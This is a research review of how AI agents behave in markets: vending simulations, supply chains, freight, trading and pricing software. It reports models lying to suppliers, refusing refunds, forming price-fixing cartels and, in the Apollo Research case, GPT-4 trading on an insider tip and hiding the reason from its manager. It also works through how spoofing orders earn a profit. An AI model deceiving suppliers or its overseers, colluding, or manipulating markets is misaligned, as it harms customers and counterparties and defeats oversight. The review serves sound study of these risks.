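Refusing refunds saved very little. Across six Arena games in July, Opus 5 paid its customers 8.54 dollars, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid 655 dollars and still won, according to TechRepublic. If both totals cover the same six games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about 109 dollars a game, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance, and Opus 5 paid less than 1.50 dollars. Paying as much as GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost Opus 5 about 108 dollars more a game, whereas it finished about 400 dollars behind. Customers may not have asked both models for the same amount, but the cost of honesty here was small compared with the differences in how well the models ran their businesses.

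GPT-5.5, which refunded everyone, also earned more in the Arena than Opus 4.7, which refunded no one. These wins do not show that paying refunds brings in more money. Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty and saved the effort of replying. A real shop that did this could lose customers or face chargebacks from card companies, so refusing refunds probably works better in the simulation than it would in practice.

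A false quote can be worth far more than refusing refunds. When Opus 5.5 claimed to pay $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, it saved $0.35 on each one it bought from the new supplier. At 20 sodas a day, that is $7 a day, or about $2,550 a year. This overstates what the lie earned, because the new supplier might have offered $1.10 or $1.20 if asked honestly. Even if honest bargaining would have achieved two-thirds of the saving, the lie would still bring in about $850 a year, several times what refusing refunds saved.

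In Andon Labs' averages for models running alone, the models that lie do not tend to earn more, though they should if lying were a large advantage.

| Model | Average final balance (dollars) | Lies to suppliers found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,619 | No |
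| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 7,524 | No |

The three models without known lies averaged 10,886 dollars, and the six that lied averaged 10,723. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, had the best result, so lying is not necessary to do well in this test.

The comparison cannot show how much any single model gains by lying, because the models also differ in how well they stock the machine, avoid scams and set prices. All three honest models come from OpenAI, so honesty may be correlated with other features of that company's training. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol and was the first OpenAI model to lie to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra earned even more without lying. A direct test would take one model at one point in a run, send the supplier either a true or an invented quote, and compare the prices the supplier offers in response.

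Collusion requires rivals, so it can't be tested with an agent running alone. In the Arena, Fable 5 started every cartel in its five games and came last. Opus 5 joined one in each of its six games and came second. Nobody has published what these models earn in the same games when they can't email one another, so it is unclear whether the cartels were profitable for the agents that formed them.

### Few runs, a known simulation and a ruthless instruction

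The small number of runs weakens the rankings more than the evidence of misconduct. Andon Labs reports an average of $11,182 ± $2,094 for Opus 5 and $10,937 ± $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so Opus 5's lead in July meant very little. One invented price list is enough to show that Opus 5.5 can produce one, but not how often a deployed model would. Andon Labs mostly publishes striking examples, and an example of a false quote doesn't show how many honest emails the same model sent.

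A more serious objection is that the models often knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Honest people bluff at poker, and a model that lies to a simulated wholesaler may likewise be treating the exercise as a game.

This objection has three weaknesses. Poker players have all accepted that others may bluff, but nothing in the published goal makes false statements part of the vending test. Fable 5 also wrote that price-fixing was wrong even in a simulation and then pursued it, so its awareness of the simulation does not fully explain its conduct. Finally, suspecting a test can also improve conduct. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it expected the simulation to punish it, and it might have behaved worse in a real market with little supervision.

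An agent could also mistake a real business for a simulation, because emails from real and simulated wholesalers both reach it as text. A model that behaves well only when it classifies the harm as real could then do real harm whenever it makes that mistake. These replies are reasons not to dismiss the results, but evidence from real businesses is still missing.

The instruction to "do whatever it takes" may have encouraged misconduct in a model already inclined to it, but it did not force the model to misbehave. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both received the instruction, and only one of them invented quotes and refused every refund. Still, a model might reasonably read the instruction as permission, and someone who gives an employee that order shares the blame for what follows.

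The permission to contact rivals is ambiguous in the same way. Opus 4.8 argued that coordinating prices was acceptable because the simulation let agents message competitors and no rule seemed to forbid it. Human shopkeepers can also phone their competitors, but that does not make it lawful to fix prices with them. Still, an agent that has only the rules of its environment to go by may take the absence of a prohibition as permission. Testing the same models in the same business with explicit rules against lying and price-fixing would show how much of the misconduct depends on the absence of such rules.

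### Evidence from outside the vending simulation

*Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026), an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, reports similar conduct in an Anthropic experiment on how well AI agents cooperate, which led to price coordination and sabotage. This makes it less likely that price coordination is only a quirk of Andon Labs' simulation, but the article gives no rate to compare with the vending results.

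A test with real money would address the objection about simulations more directly. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, AI models invent their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The 15 businesses on display include Same Day Funeral Programs, Translated by Tomorrow and Santa Picked Up. Ten had sold nothing, and the other five had made 12 sales between them. Together the 15 had lost 2,742 dollars, with individual losses from 18 to 503 dollars.

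These sales and loss figures don't measure honesty. The agents have had so few customers that they have had little chance to refuse a refund, and those selling different things, such as funeral programmes and translations, have no common price to fix. MMM-Bench could become a useful test of deception if the businesses grow, because their customers and suppliers are real people who can complain. To test for collusion, it would need several agents selling the same thing.

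## What is known about supply chains and logistics?

The vending agents mostly lied to suppliers about other suppliers' prices. In a longer supply chain, firms also have reason to mislead one another about demand. A supplier must often build capacity before its customer places a firm order, and the customer gains from capacity it does not pay for.

### Why buyers inflate their forecasts

*Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) studied this conflict in an experiment with human subjects. A manufacturer has a private forecast of demand and reports it to a supplier, which then decides how much capacity to build. The report is free and non-binding, and the supplier cannot check it.

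*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) later gave the same game to language models, with payoffs that make the incentive easy to calculate. Demand is 250 units, plus an adjustment between −150 and 150 that only the manufacturer sees, plus a random shock between −75 and 75. Each unit sold earns the manufacturer 25 and the supplier 75, but the supplier pays 60 for each unit of capacity, used or not.

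Suppose the adjustment is zero, so demand will fall between 175 and 325. An extra unit of capacity pays for itself only if the chance of selling it is at least 60/75, or 80 per cent. A supplier that knows the forecast therefore builds 205 units. If it believes whatever the manufacturer reports, exaggeration has these effects:

| Reported adjustment | Capacity | Manufacturer's expected profit | Supplier's expected profit |
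|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | 205 | 5,050 | 2,850 |
| 50 | 255 | 5,842 | 2,225 |
| 100 | 305 | 6,217 | 350 |

A supplier that expects an exaggeration of 50 can subtract 50 from every report. The exaggerating manufacturer then gets 205 units again, but an honest one gets only 155 and earns 3,875. The honest manufacturer would also have to exaggerate by 50 to get 205 units.

In standard theory, this continues until the report is worthless, so the supplier ignores it and builds about 159 units every time. Averaged over all possible forecasts, the manufacturer then earns about 3,756 and the supplier about 1,717. Both would earn more if the manufacturer always told the truth and the supplier always believed it.

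People did better than the theory predicts. The manufacturers in the experiment sent higher reports when their forecasts were higher, and suppliers built more capacity after higher reports. According to Zhang and colleagues, several research groups later repeated the experiment and got consistent results.

### What language models report

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 language models in this game, each playing 40 manufacturers and 40 suppliers for 30 rounds. The prompts gave maximising profit as the goal. With every model, manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and with all but the smallest model, suppliers responded to higher reports with clearly more capacity.

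The researchers measured how much the report rises when the forecast rises by one unit. The figure was 0.99 for Qwen-32B and 0.39 for GPT-4. It measures how informative the reports are, not whether they are honest. A manufacturer that always adds 50 to its forecast scores a perfect 1, although every report is false. One that always reports the midpoint between its forecast and the maximum scores 0.5.

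The individual reports from Qwen-72B are better evidence. Most were close to the true forecast, although exaggeration would probably have worked, since suppliers run by the same model often built more than was justified even if they fully trusted the report. But the experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without dedicated reasoning. Newer models invented quotes in the vending test, so Qwen-72B's honesty is weak evidence of how a current purchasing agent would behave.

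### A factory that can lie about its stock

Suppliers can also mislead their customers. In *Sharing is caring*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) trained a factory and a retailer with deep reinforcement learning. Before the retailer ordered, the factory could reveal its stock level, send a random false figure or send nothing. In some runs, each agent's reward depended only on its own results. In others, which the researchers call collaborative, each agent's reward also fell when the other ran out of stock.

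These are the average rewards when customer demand was low:

| Reward scheme | Factory's message | Factory | Retailer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own results | None | 43 | −95 | −52 |
| Own results | True | 72 | −191 | −119 |
| Own results | False | −6 | −139 | −145 |
| Collaborative | None | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Collaborative | True | 110 | −88 | 22 |
| Collaborative | False | −10 | −135 | −145 |

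Wang and colleagues conclude that telling the truth benefits both firms when demand is low. However, they compare truth under the collaborative scheme with silence under the other scheme, so the comparison changes both the scheme and whether the factory tells the truth. Within either scheme, the factory gained from telling the truth and the retailer lost more than 90.

When demand was high, false figures raised the factory's reward by 0.9 per cent compared with silence and lowered the retailer's by 0.7 per cent. These differences are averages over ten repeats and are small enough that they could be due to chance. A random number contains no information about stock, so a retailer that learned to ignore it would do as well as it would with silence.

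The factory could also choose its message each time. When demand was low and it was rewarded only for its own results, it sent false figures 40 per cent of the time, although constant lying was the worst policy for it. The experiment measures false statements, but the factory's lying did not match what was profitable and looks more like poor learning than deception. Wang and colleagues note that a more strategic form of lying might earn the factory more.

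### Unstable orders

Most experiments on ordering use the beer game, a simulation that *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) traces to MIT in the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next stage up, and orders and deliveries take time to arrive. A small rise in customer demand can lead the retailer to order a little extra, the wholesaler to order even more, and the factory to produce far too much. Researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect.

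In Zhang and colleagues' version, each unit of stock costs 0.50 dollars a week and each unfilled order costs 1 dollar. Only a few models ordered more steadily when stock data was shared, although sharing it should help. With GPT-4, the retailer's and wholesaler's orders became steadier, but the distributor's and factory's orders spiked sharply. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that LLM agents can order differently from run to run even when demand and stock are the same.

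All four players in the beer game share the goal of minimising the chain's total cost, so none of them gains by misleading another. These experiments measure only cost and instability. However, they show that a confused agent can order far more than it needs, so excessive orders in real data are not enough to establish deception.

When supply is short, buyers can deliberately mislead a supplier by ordering more than they need. Suppose a supplier has 100 units and divides them in proportion to orders between two shops that each need 60. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. The other shop then has a reason to inflate its order too. The beer game cannot be used to test this, because each supplier in it has only one customer.

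### Negotiating with suppliers

A buyer that overstates demand to get capacity may understate it when negotiating a price. If the goods will earn the buyer 100 dollars, it would accept any price up to 100, but it will probably pay less if the seller thinks the goods will earn only 60.

Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of them, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the strongest never did.

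Liang and Xu measure efficiency, how the parties divide the gains and how often agents accept losing contracts. These measures do not show whether a buyer lied about demand. However, the discount factors in the prompts, which both sides knew, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the division of gains that the design produced. In a real negotiation the other side would not know a firm's discount factor, so a firm in a hurry has good reason to have its agent pretend to be patient.

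*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) measures deception directly, but in general bargaining scenarios rather than a supply chain. A separate language model with complete information about each scenario judged each agent's honesty and gullibility. In several training set-ups, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the bargaining outcome produced stronger but less honest agents. When both sides trained together, they settled on aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and reduced the total gains.

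This is stronger evidence than the vending transcripts that a profit objective can itself cause lying, because the researchers could compare agents before and after training. The evidence still depends on the judge classifying statements correctly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented alternative offers to strengthen their position even though its researchers hadn't trained them this way, so such training isn't necessary for deception.

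### Platforms, sellers and shopping agents

Shopping agents add a stage to the supply chain between the seller and the customer. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform, six sellers and an agent that chooses products for customers. Collusion is "vertical" when the firms involved operate at different stages of the chain, unlike rival sellers, which operate at the same stage.

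Language models tend to favour products near the top of a list. In a test that Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half 77 per cent of the time. The simulated shopper is a formula with biases of this kind, not a live language model. Each product's score rises with quality, falls with price, and includes bonuses for a high position, a badge or a persuasive description. The probability of choosing a product is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score.

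The platform and the sellers are separate Q-learners. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments, and the sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to tune their descriptions. Affonso measures customers' benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Customers' benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
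| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects added up, customers would lose 17.4 per cent when both learn. The choice formula explains part of the extra loss. A description that adds one point to a product's score raises a 10 per cent chance of selection to 23 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent. The platform sells positions, and persuasion is therefore worth more to a seller who has a good one.

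The sellers' tactics alone helped customers because the better sellers had higher margins and invested more in their descriptions. In runs where Affonso fixed the ranking rule, the tactics still helped customers as long as quality had at least a third of the weight. When the ranking depended only on payments, the tactics reduced customers' benefit by 69 per cent.

None of this is collusion under the definition used for rival sellers. The platform and the sellers do not observe each other's strategies, and neither has to punish the other to maintain the arrangement, because each gains from exploiting the shopper whatever the other does. The simulation does not measure deception either. Each seller chooses a level of manipulation from 0 to 3, but the model does not record whether the seller's claims are true.

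The harm appeared in all 100 trials. But to match earlier tests of real models, Affonso made the effect of position eight to ten times as large as the variation in quality and price. Much of the result follows from that assumption. Position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4 per cent. When persuasive descriptions were the only bias, customers gained about 10 per cent. An agent that shuffled the list before reading it might therefore avoid most of the harm, at least in this model.

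### Freight auctions

Shippers often buy truck transport one load at a time, through a broker or an auction. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) notes that shippers and carriers both have an incentive to hide the price they would accept, so the broker has to guess a price that suits both. In *Strategic bidding in freight transport using deep reinforcement learning* (van Heeswijk, 2021), a shipper and a carrier learned to bid for individual containers. Their behaviour matched the Nash equilibrium about 95 per cent of the time in predictable markets and about 85 per cent in highly random ones. The experiment had only one carrier, so it could not test for collusion between carriers.

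The argument that freight auctions favour collusion is theoretical. Suppose two carriers bid for the same route every week. The job costs either of them 1,000 dollars, the shipper will pay up to 1,500, and the lowest bid wins. Competition pushes the price towards 1,000. If the carriers take turns winning at 1,500, each earns 500 dollars every other week.

A carrier that undercuts when it is not its turn gains almost 500 dollars immediately but loses all later profit if the other responds by competing permanently. Waiting for its turns is worth 500 × δ/(1 − δ²) dollars, where δ is the weekly discount factor, so the rotation is stable if δ is at least 0.62. With more carriers, each waits longer for its turn, and the threshold rises to about 0.86 for five carriers and 0.93 for ten.

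How often the auction takes place matters as much as the number of carriers. If a carrier values money next year 10 per cent less than money now, its discount factor is about 0.9 for an annual auction, which is too low for ten carriers to sustain a rotation. For a weekly auction it is above 0.99, which is easily high enough.

Published results make undercutting easier to detect. If two carriers notice it only half the time, perhaps because the shipper sometimes gives the job to an outsider without naming the winner, the threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.78.

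Shared routing software could also help carriers collude. A carrier with an empty truck nearby has an honest reason to bid low, but its rivals may mistake the low bid for cheating. If they all use the same software to estimate costs, they can judge better which low bids to punish. The software might also steer carriers towards different routes, much as GPT-4o agents divided products between firms in the quantity-setting experiment. But truck positions and costs change every day, so taking fixed turns to win loads is expensive when the next carrier in line is far away.

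Evidence from other auctions gives this argument some support. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports earlier research by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which Q-learners held their bids down more when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest bid. It also cites a 2008 study that reached similar conclusions for reverse auctions, where the lowest bid wins, as in freight. But it notes that the main bidding systems on large auction platforms do not learn this way, because they have to spread a limited budget over many auctions. A carrier with ten trucks has a similar problem, since a truck on one job is unavailable for the next.

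### Ride-hailing and delivery

A ride-hailing platform has to attract both riders and drivers, so collusion could raise fares, lower drivers' pay or both. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) simulated platforms that use AI to set prices and found that they generally colluded less as the alternatives to using a platform improved. Its sensitivity analysis suggests that the high prices in the simulations probably reflect tacit collusion.

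The paper recommends better public transport and more e-bikes as ways to lower fares. It contrasts these measures with a Minneapolis ordinance that set minimum pay for drivers, after which Uber and Lyft announced they would leave the city. The simulation supports the general claim that better alternatives lower fares, but it does not estimate how much a new bus route or e-bike scheme would lower them in a real city. Food delivery platforms also connect customers with workers, so better alternatives might limit collusion there too, but that is an extrapolation from the ride-hailing model.

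## Do trading agents collude or manipulate financial markets?

Securities traders profit by knowing more about an asset than whoever takes the other side of the trade, rather than by overcharging customers. Traders who share the same knowledge can gain if they all place smaller orders, because large orders move the price against all of them.

### The Kyle market

Most of this research builds on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In the model, informed traders know what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker takes the other side of the trades and sets the price, but it sees only the total of all orders. When the total is high, some of the buying probably comes from informed traders, so the market maker raises the price.

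Suppose an asset is usually worth 100 dollars, but two informed traders know that today it is worth 112. Each share of net buying raises the price by 1 dollar, and the noise traders' orders cancel out. The profits are the same as in the earlier Cournot example. Each trader earns 16 dollars if both buy the competitive 4 shares and 18 if both buy 3. A trader that buys 4.5 shares while the other buys 3 earns 20.25.

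Restraint also makes the price less accurate, because the price rises to 106 dollars instead of 108. Under Tran and Yu's formulas for this market, if noise orders vary as much as the asset's value, total orders reveal two-thirds of the variance in value when the two traders compete and half when they form a cartel. Forming a cartel raises their joint profit, which the noise traders pay, by only 6 per cent, from 0.47 to 0.50, but removes a quarter of the information in the price. Investors who never trade with the cartel can also lose if they rely on prices to decide where to put their money.

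Noise makes a cartel harder to enforce. If traders see only the price, they cannot tell whether a partner bought 4.5 shares instead of 3 or whether a noise trader bought the extra 1.5.

### Q-learners as informed traders

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders with Q-learners. They also added investors who ignore news and instead buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. The market maker mainly balances orders when there are many of these investors, and mainly tries to work out the asset's value when there are few.

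Each Q-learner receives as input the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. It chooses from 15 order sizes, so its table has 46,500 cells. In the main experiments, two programs with a discount factor of 0.95 traded in 1,000 separate sessions for each setting. A session counted as settled once neither program's preferred orders had changed for a million periods. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle.

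The programs earned more than the competitive profit at every level of noise tested. With many investors who ignored news, the profit index was high when noise was low, fell as noise increased, and then rose again. At low noise the index was about 0.75, but the programs' profits were only about 10 per cent above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of two traders would earn only 12.5 per cent more than competing traders. In Lee's four-seller pricing market, an index of 0.75 would mean that profits had more than doubled.

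### Punishment when noise is low

When noise was low and many investors ignored news, the programs learned to punish large orders. Dou and colleagues explain that the programs trade mostly at random early in training, and large orders earn the most against a random opponent. Both programs therefore start to prefer large orders. These orders push the price close to the asset's value and leave little profit, so the programs lower their estimates of what large orders earn.

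Eventually, small orders have the higher estimated profit after any period in which the price moved only moderately. Small orders also keep the next price movement moderate, so the programs stay in this profitable situation and its estimates rise further. After a sharp price movement, however, large orders still have the higher estimate. If one program places a large order, the price moves sharply and both programs then trade heavily.

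The researchers forced one settled program to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more in that period, but in the next one both programs traded heavily and earned less than usual. The researchers also added an unexpected noise order to test whether the programs would punish a price movement that neither had caused. The programs ignored a noise order worth 0.25 per cent of their usual order, but responded with similar strength to orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent. Like the sellers in Calzolari and colleagues' experiment, they sometimes started a price war when nobody had cheated.

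When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, the profit index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs' reactions to past prices kept their profits high. The evidence that cheating was unprofitable is weaker. Dou and colleagues report that small departures from the learned strategies were unprofitable. Tran and Yu rebuilt the low-noise market and also found that rivals responded to a forced deviation, but the deviation still gained about 1 per cent of a period's competitive profit.

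### "Artificial stupidity" when noise is high

When noise was high, the programs still kept their orders small, but they did not respond when a rival placed a larger one. Dou and colleagues attribute the small orders to a learning bias they call "artificial stupidity".

Suppose noise traders buy or sell 4 shares with equal probability, and the rival always buys 3. Buying 3 shares earns our program 18 dollars on average, and buying 4.5 earns 20.25. The program starts with these correct estimates, has a learning rate of 0.5 and gives no weight to future profit.

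1. The program buys 4.5 shares. Noise traders also buy, which pushes up the price, and the program earns only 2.25 dollars. Its estimate for the larger order falls to 11.25.
2. The smaller order, still estimated at 18, now looks better. The program will normally keep choosing it until its estimate drops below 11.25, which would take at least two unlucky periods in a row.
3. If noise traders had sold in the first period instead, the program would have earned 38.25, and its estimate for the larger order would have risen to 29.25. It would then have kept placing that order, and later results would have corrected the estimate.

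The program therefore gathers more evidence about an order after good luck and stops after bad luck. It is more likely to abandon larger orders this way because noise has a bigger effect on their profits. Random exploration can lead it to try a larger order again, but when noise is high, a few extra trials are often as misleading as the first.

The bias occurs even without a rival. Tran and Yu ran a single Q-learner that gave no weight to future profit, and with a learning rate of 0.15 it ordered about a third less than it should have. When they paired two forward-looking Q-learners, the index for trading volume was 0.86, close to the cartel level. But neither responded when the other was forced to trade more, and the deviation gained 23 per cent of a period's competitive profit. Programs that ignored the future, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even less than a cartel would.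 The under-trading disappeared when the programs updated their estimates for every order size, including those they had not chosen.

### Does "collusion" fit both cases?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" in both cases. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say their programs had no agreement, communication or intent.

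Brown's objection is reasonable for the everyday meaning of collusion, but the economic definition depends on punishment rather than agreement. By that standard, the low-noise programs come close to collusion, while the high-noise programs make a mistake that happens to benefit them. Dou and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires only that traders earn more than they would by competing and that each could gain in the short run at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning bias may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition.

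They also argue that collusion deserves attention whether it comes from punishment or from a learning bias, because both harm the market in similar ways. In both cases, higher collusive profits went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, meaning that orders moved the price more. But extra noise weakens punishment and strengthens the learning bias, while giving more weight to future profit helps punishment work and barely affects the bias. Adding noise to published prices could therefore worsen collusion that comes from the learning bias.

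The bias also depends on traders making the same mistake. In the 112-dollar example, a trader without the bias would buy 4.5 shares when its rival buys 3, and take most of the gain. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns more generally that agents trained on similar data or running the same model may make the same errors. Markets can produce accurate prices even when individual traders are naive, but the usual argument for this assumes their errors are independent.

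### Who pays, and how soon

With many news-ignoring investors and low noise, each program earned about 54 per period, and those investors lost about 108 in total. Two competing traders would have earned about 49 each, so the programs' restraint added only about 5 to each program's earnings, and most of the investors' loss would have occurred anyway. At high noise, the investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. When there were few news-ignoring investors, noise traders bore the losses.

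The objection about training time applies here too. Each period in the model involves a new asset whose value becomes known at the end of the period, such as an option about to expire. Even at one period a minute, around the clock, 20 million periods would take 38 years. Like Calvano and colleagues, Dou and colleagues answer that firms can train such programs in simulation. But their main experiments do not show how well the restraint would last against rivals trained elsewhere.

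Market makers, who earn the spread between the price at which they buy and the price at which they sell, can also restrain competition. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong trained competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning and found that they settled on spreads above the competitive level. A wide spread costs everyone who trades, informed or not. But as with high prices for goods, a wide spread alone does not prove that market makers punish those who narrow it.

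### Language models in the Kyle market

Tran and Yu also had ten language models play the informed traders, without training them for the role. The prompt asked them to maximise total profit and didn't mention competition or punishment. Only two of 140 tests of forced deviations produced a statistically significant response, about as many as expected by chance. The models earned no more than the competitive profit, so there was no collusion to enforce.

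Some trading agents still looked like a cartel when judged by trading volume. Informed traders should trade more when noise traders place larger orders, because their own larger orders are then easier to hide. Qwen3-8B barely changed its orders. Its volume index was −5.10 in a market with little noise trading, suggesting fierce competition, and 1.37 in a market with much more, suggesting more restraint than a cartel would show. GPT-5.5 adjusted its orders and stayed close to the competitive equilibrium in both markets.

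Letting traders communicate changed what they wrote more than how they traded. When two Qwen3-8B traders could send one message per period, they proposed acting together in about four in five messages. None of the messages contained a threat, and neither trader responded when the other deviated. Larger models, or a channel that allows real negotiation, might produce a different result.

### Price-fixing in auctions

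In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and the auction matches them. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language models as sellers. Sellers coordinated more when they could message one another. How much they coordinated also varied between models and changed under pressure from authority figures, such as urgent demands or signs of oversight. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each seller's reasoning and actions for signs of coordination, including ideas the seller had only considered, so the ratings are better evidence that sellers were inclined to collude than that prices rose.

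A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes a similar experiment in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded over eight rounds. Their only instructed goal was to maximise cumulative profit. The agents could send messages or stay silent, and the prompt did not suggest coordinating. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning, much like the carriers in the earlier freight example.

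OpenAI's o3 read the records and scored each game for illegality on a scale of 0 to 10. These are the shares of games that scored at least 7 for some of the models:

| Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ranking depends on one judge, which also scored its own games. The evidence that reasoning encourages price-fixing is inconsistent. The gap between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its general model V3 suggests that it does, but Grok 3 Mini scored only 30 per cent with high reasoning.

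The messages are clear evidence that the agents tried to fix prices. It is less clear that they succeeded, because the post does not compare prices with those in games without messages. The post says that agents enforced their price floors, but most of its examples are appeals not to undercut, and nobody forced an agent to undercut to see whether the others would punish it.

The auction's rules also make some agreements look worse than they were. Each trade takes place halfway between the bid and the asking price. In one game, Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so they traded at 52. The price would have been the same if both had named 52. The wide gap probably helped them get matched ahead of others, which could harm rival buyers and sellers. But the agreement did not raise the price between the two of them, so it is quite different from three sellers agreeing on a minimum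 price.

### Orders placed to mislead

Traders can also mislead one another without sending messages. Spoofing means placing orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, then cancelling them before they execute. Suppose a trading program has 1,000 shares to sell, and the highest bid is $10.00. It places an order to buy 5,000 shares at $9.99. Other programs treat this as a sign of demand and raise their bids to $10.02. The first program sells its shares at that price, earns an extra $20 and cancels the large order.

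The risk is that someone sells 5,000 shares to the trader before it cancels the order. If it can resell them only at 9.98, it loses 50 dollars. Spoofing is profitable on average in this example if the chance of that loss is below 20/70, or about 29 per cent. A reinforcement-learning program can learn to spoof without any concept of deception if it tries this sequence of orders often enough to find that it is profitable.

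In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated a market in which some traders used other people's orders to predict prices. A simple spoofer, whose strategy the researchers had scripted, could mislead these traders and move the price. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) derived conditions under which a market-making program learns to manipulate by itself. It does so more often when it is more willing to hold unwanted shares, which makes sense because the main risk of spoofing is being left with such shares. The researchers also found that conditions in Nasdaq data favoured this learning, and that two such programs could learn to coordinate their manipulation. These results make learned spoofing plausible in real markets but do not show that any deployed program has done it.

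Cancelled orders are weak evidence of spoofing, because honest market makers constantly cancel orders as prices change. A better test would be to run the suspected trading program in a simulated market where other traders ignore unfilled orders. If it stops placing and cancelling large orders there, it was probably placing them to influence other traders. That would meet the definition of deception used here, though liability under market-abuse law may also depend on what someone intended.

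### Trading on a tip and hiding it

In 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated company's investments (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn). The model was put under pressure with messages about the firm's poor results, and then a colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it usually bought the shares anyway. It consistently hid the real reason for the trade when reporting to its manager, and it often denied using the tip when asked directly.

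The model's trade and its report to its manager raise different problems. Trading on better information is not deceptive in itself, and every informed trader in the Kyle market profits by doing so. The model deceived its manager by giving a false explanation for the trade. Nobody had instructed or trained it to lie, which made the experiment an early example of a language model strategically deceiving the people it worked for. However, the researchers designed the scenario to make the tip tempting, so the experiment does not show how often a trading agent would do this in ordinary work.

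A later open model, Llama 3.3 70B, also concealed insider trading in a version of the scenario. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) used this version to test whether probes, which are simple classifiers, could detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers well in these tests. They could help a firm supervise its own agent, but an outside trader has no access to the agent's internal activity.

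Neither experiment is a good basis for predicting what a 2026 model would do with a tip. In the vending simulation, even successive models from the same company differed in whether they lied to suppliers, so a firm would need to test the model it plans to use.

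## Have pricing algorithms raised prices in real markets?

In the experiments, researchers knew the competitive price and could force an agent to deviate. In a real market, they usually have only the prices firms charged, and sometimes the quantities sold. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes three obstacles. Firms rarely disclose when they start using pricing software. Those that adopt it may differ from other firms in ways that also affect prices. And if the software did raise prices, it may have done so without collusion, for instance by charging more to customers willing to pay more.

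Evidence that prices rose does not alone show that software caused the rise. Even if software did cause it, the firms may not have colluded, and the software may not have learned to collude without help.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report each price change within a minute, and the prices are public. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues used these reports to measure the margins of about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. A station's margin is its price before tax minus the regional wholesale price. Stations without pricing software had an average margin of 8.3 cents a litre.

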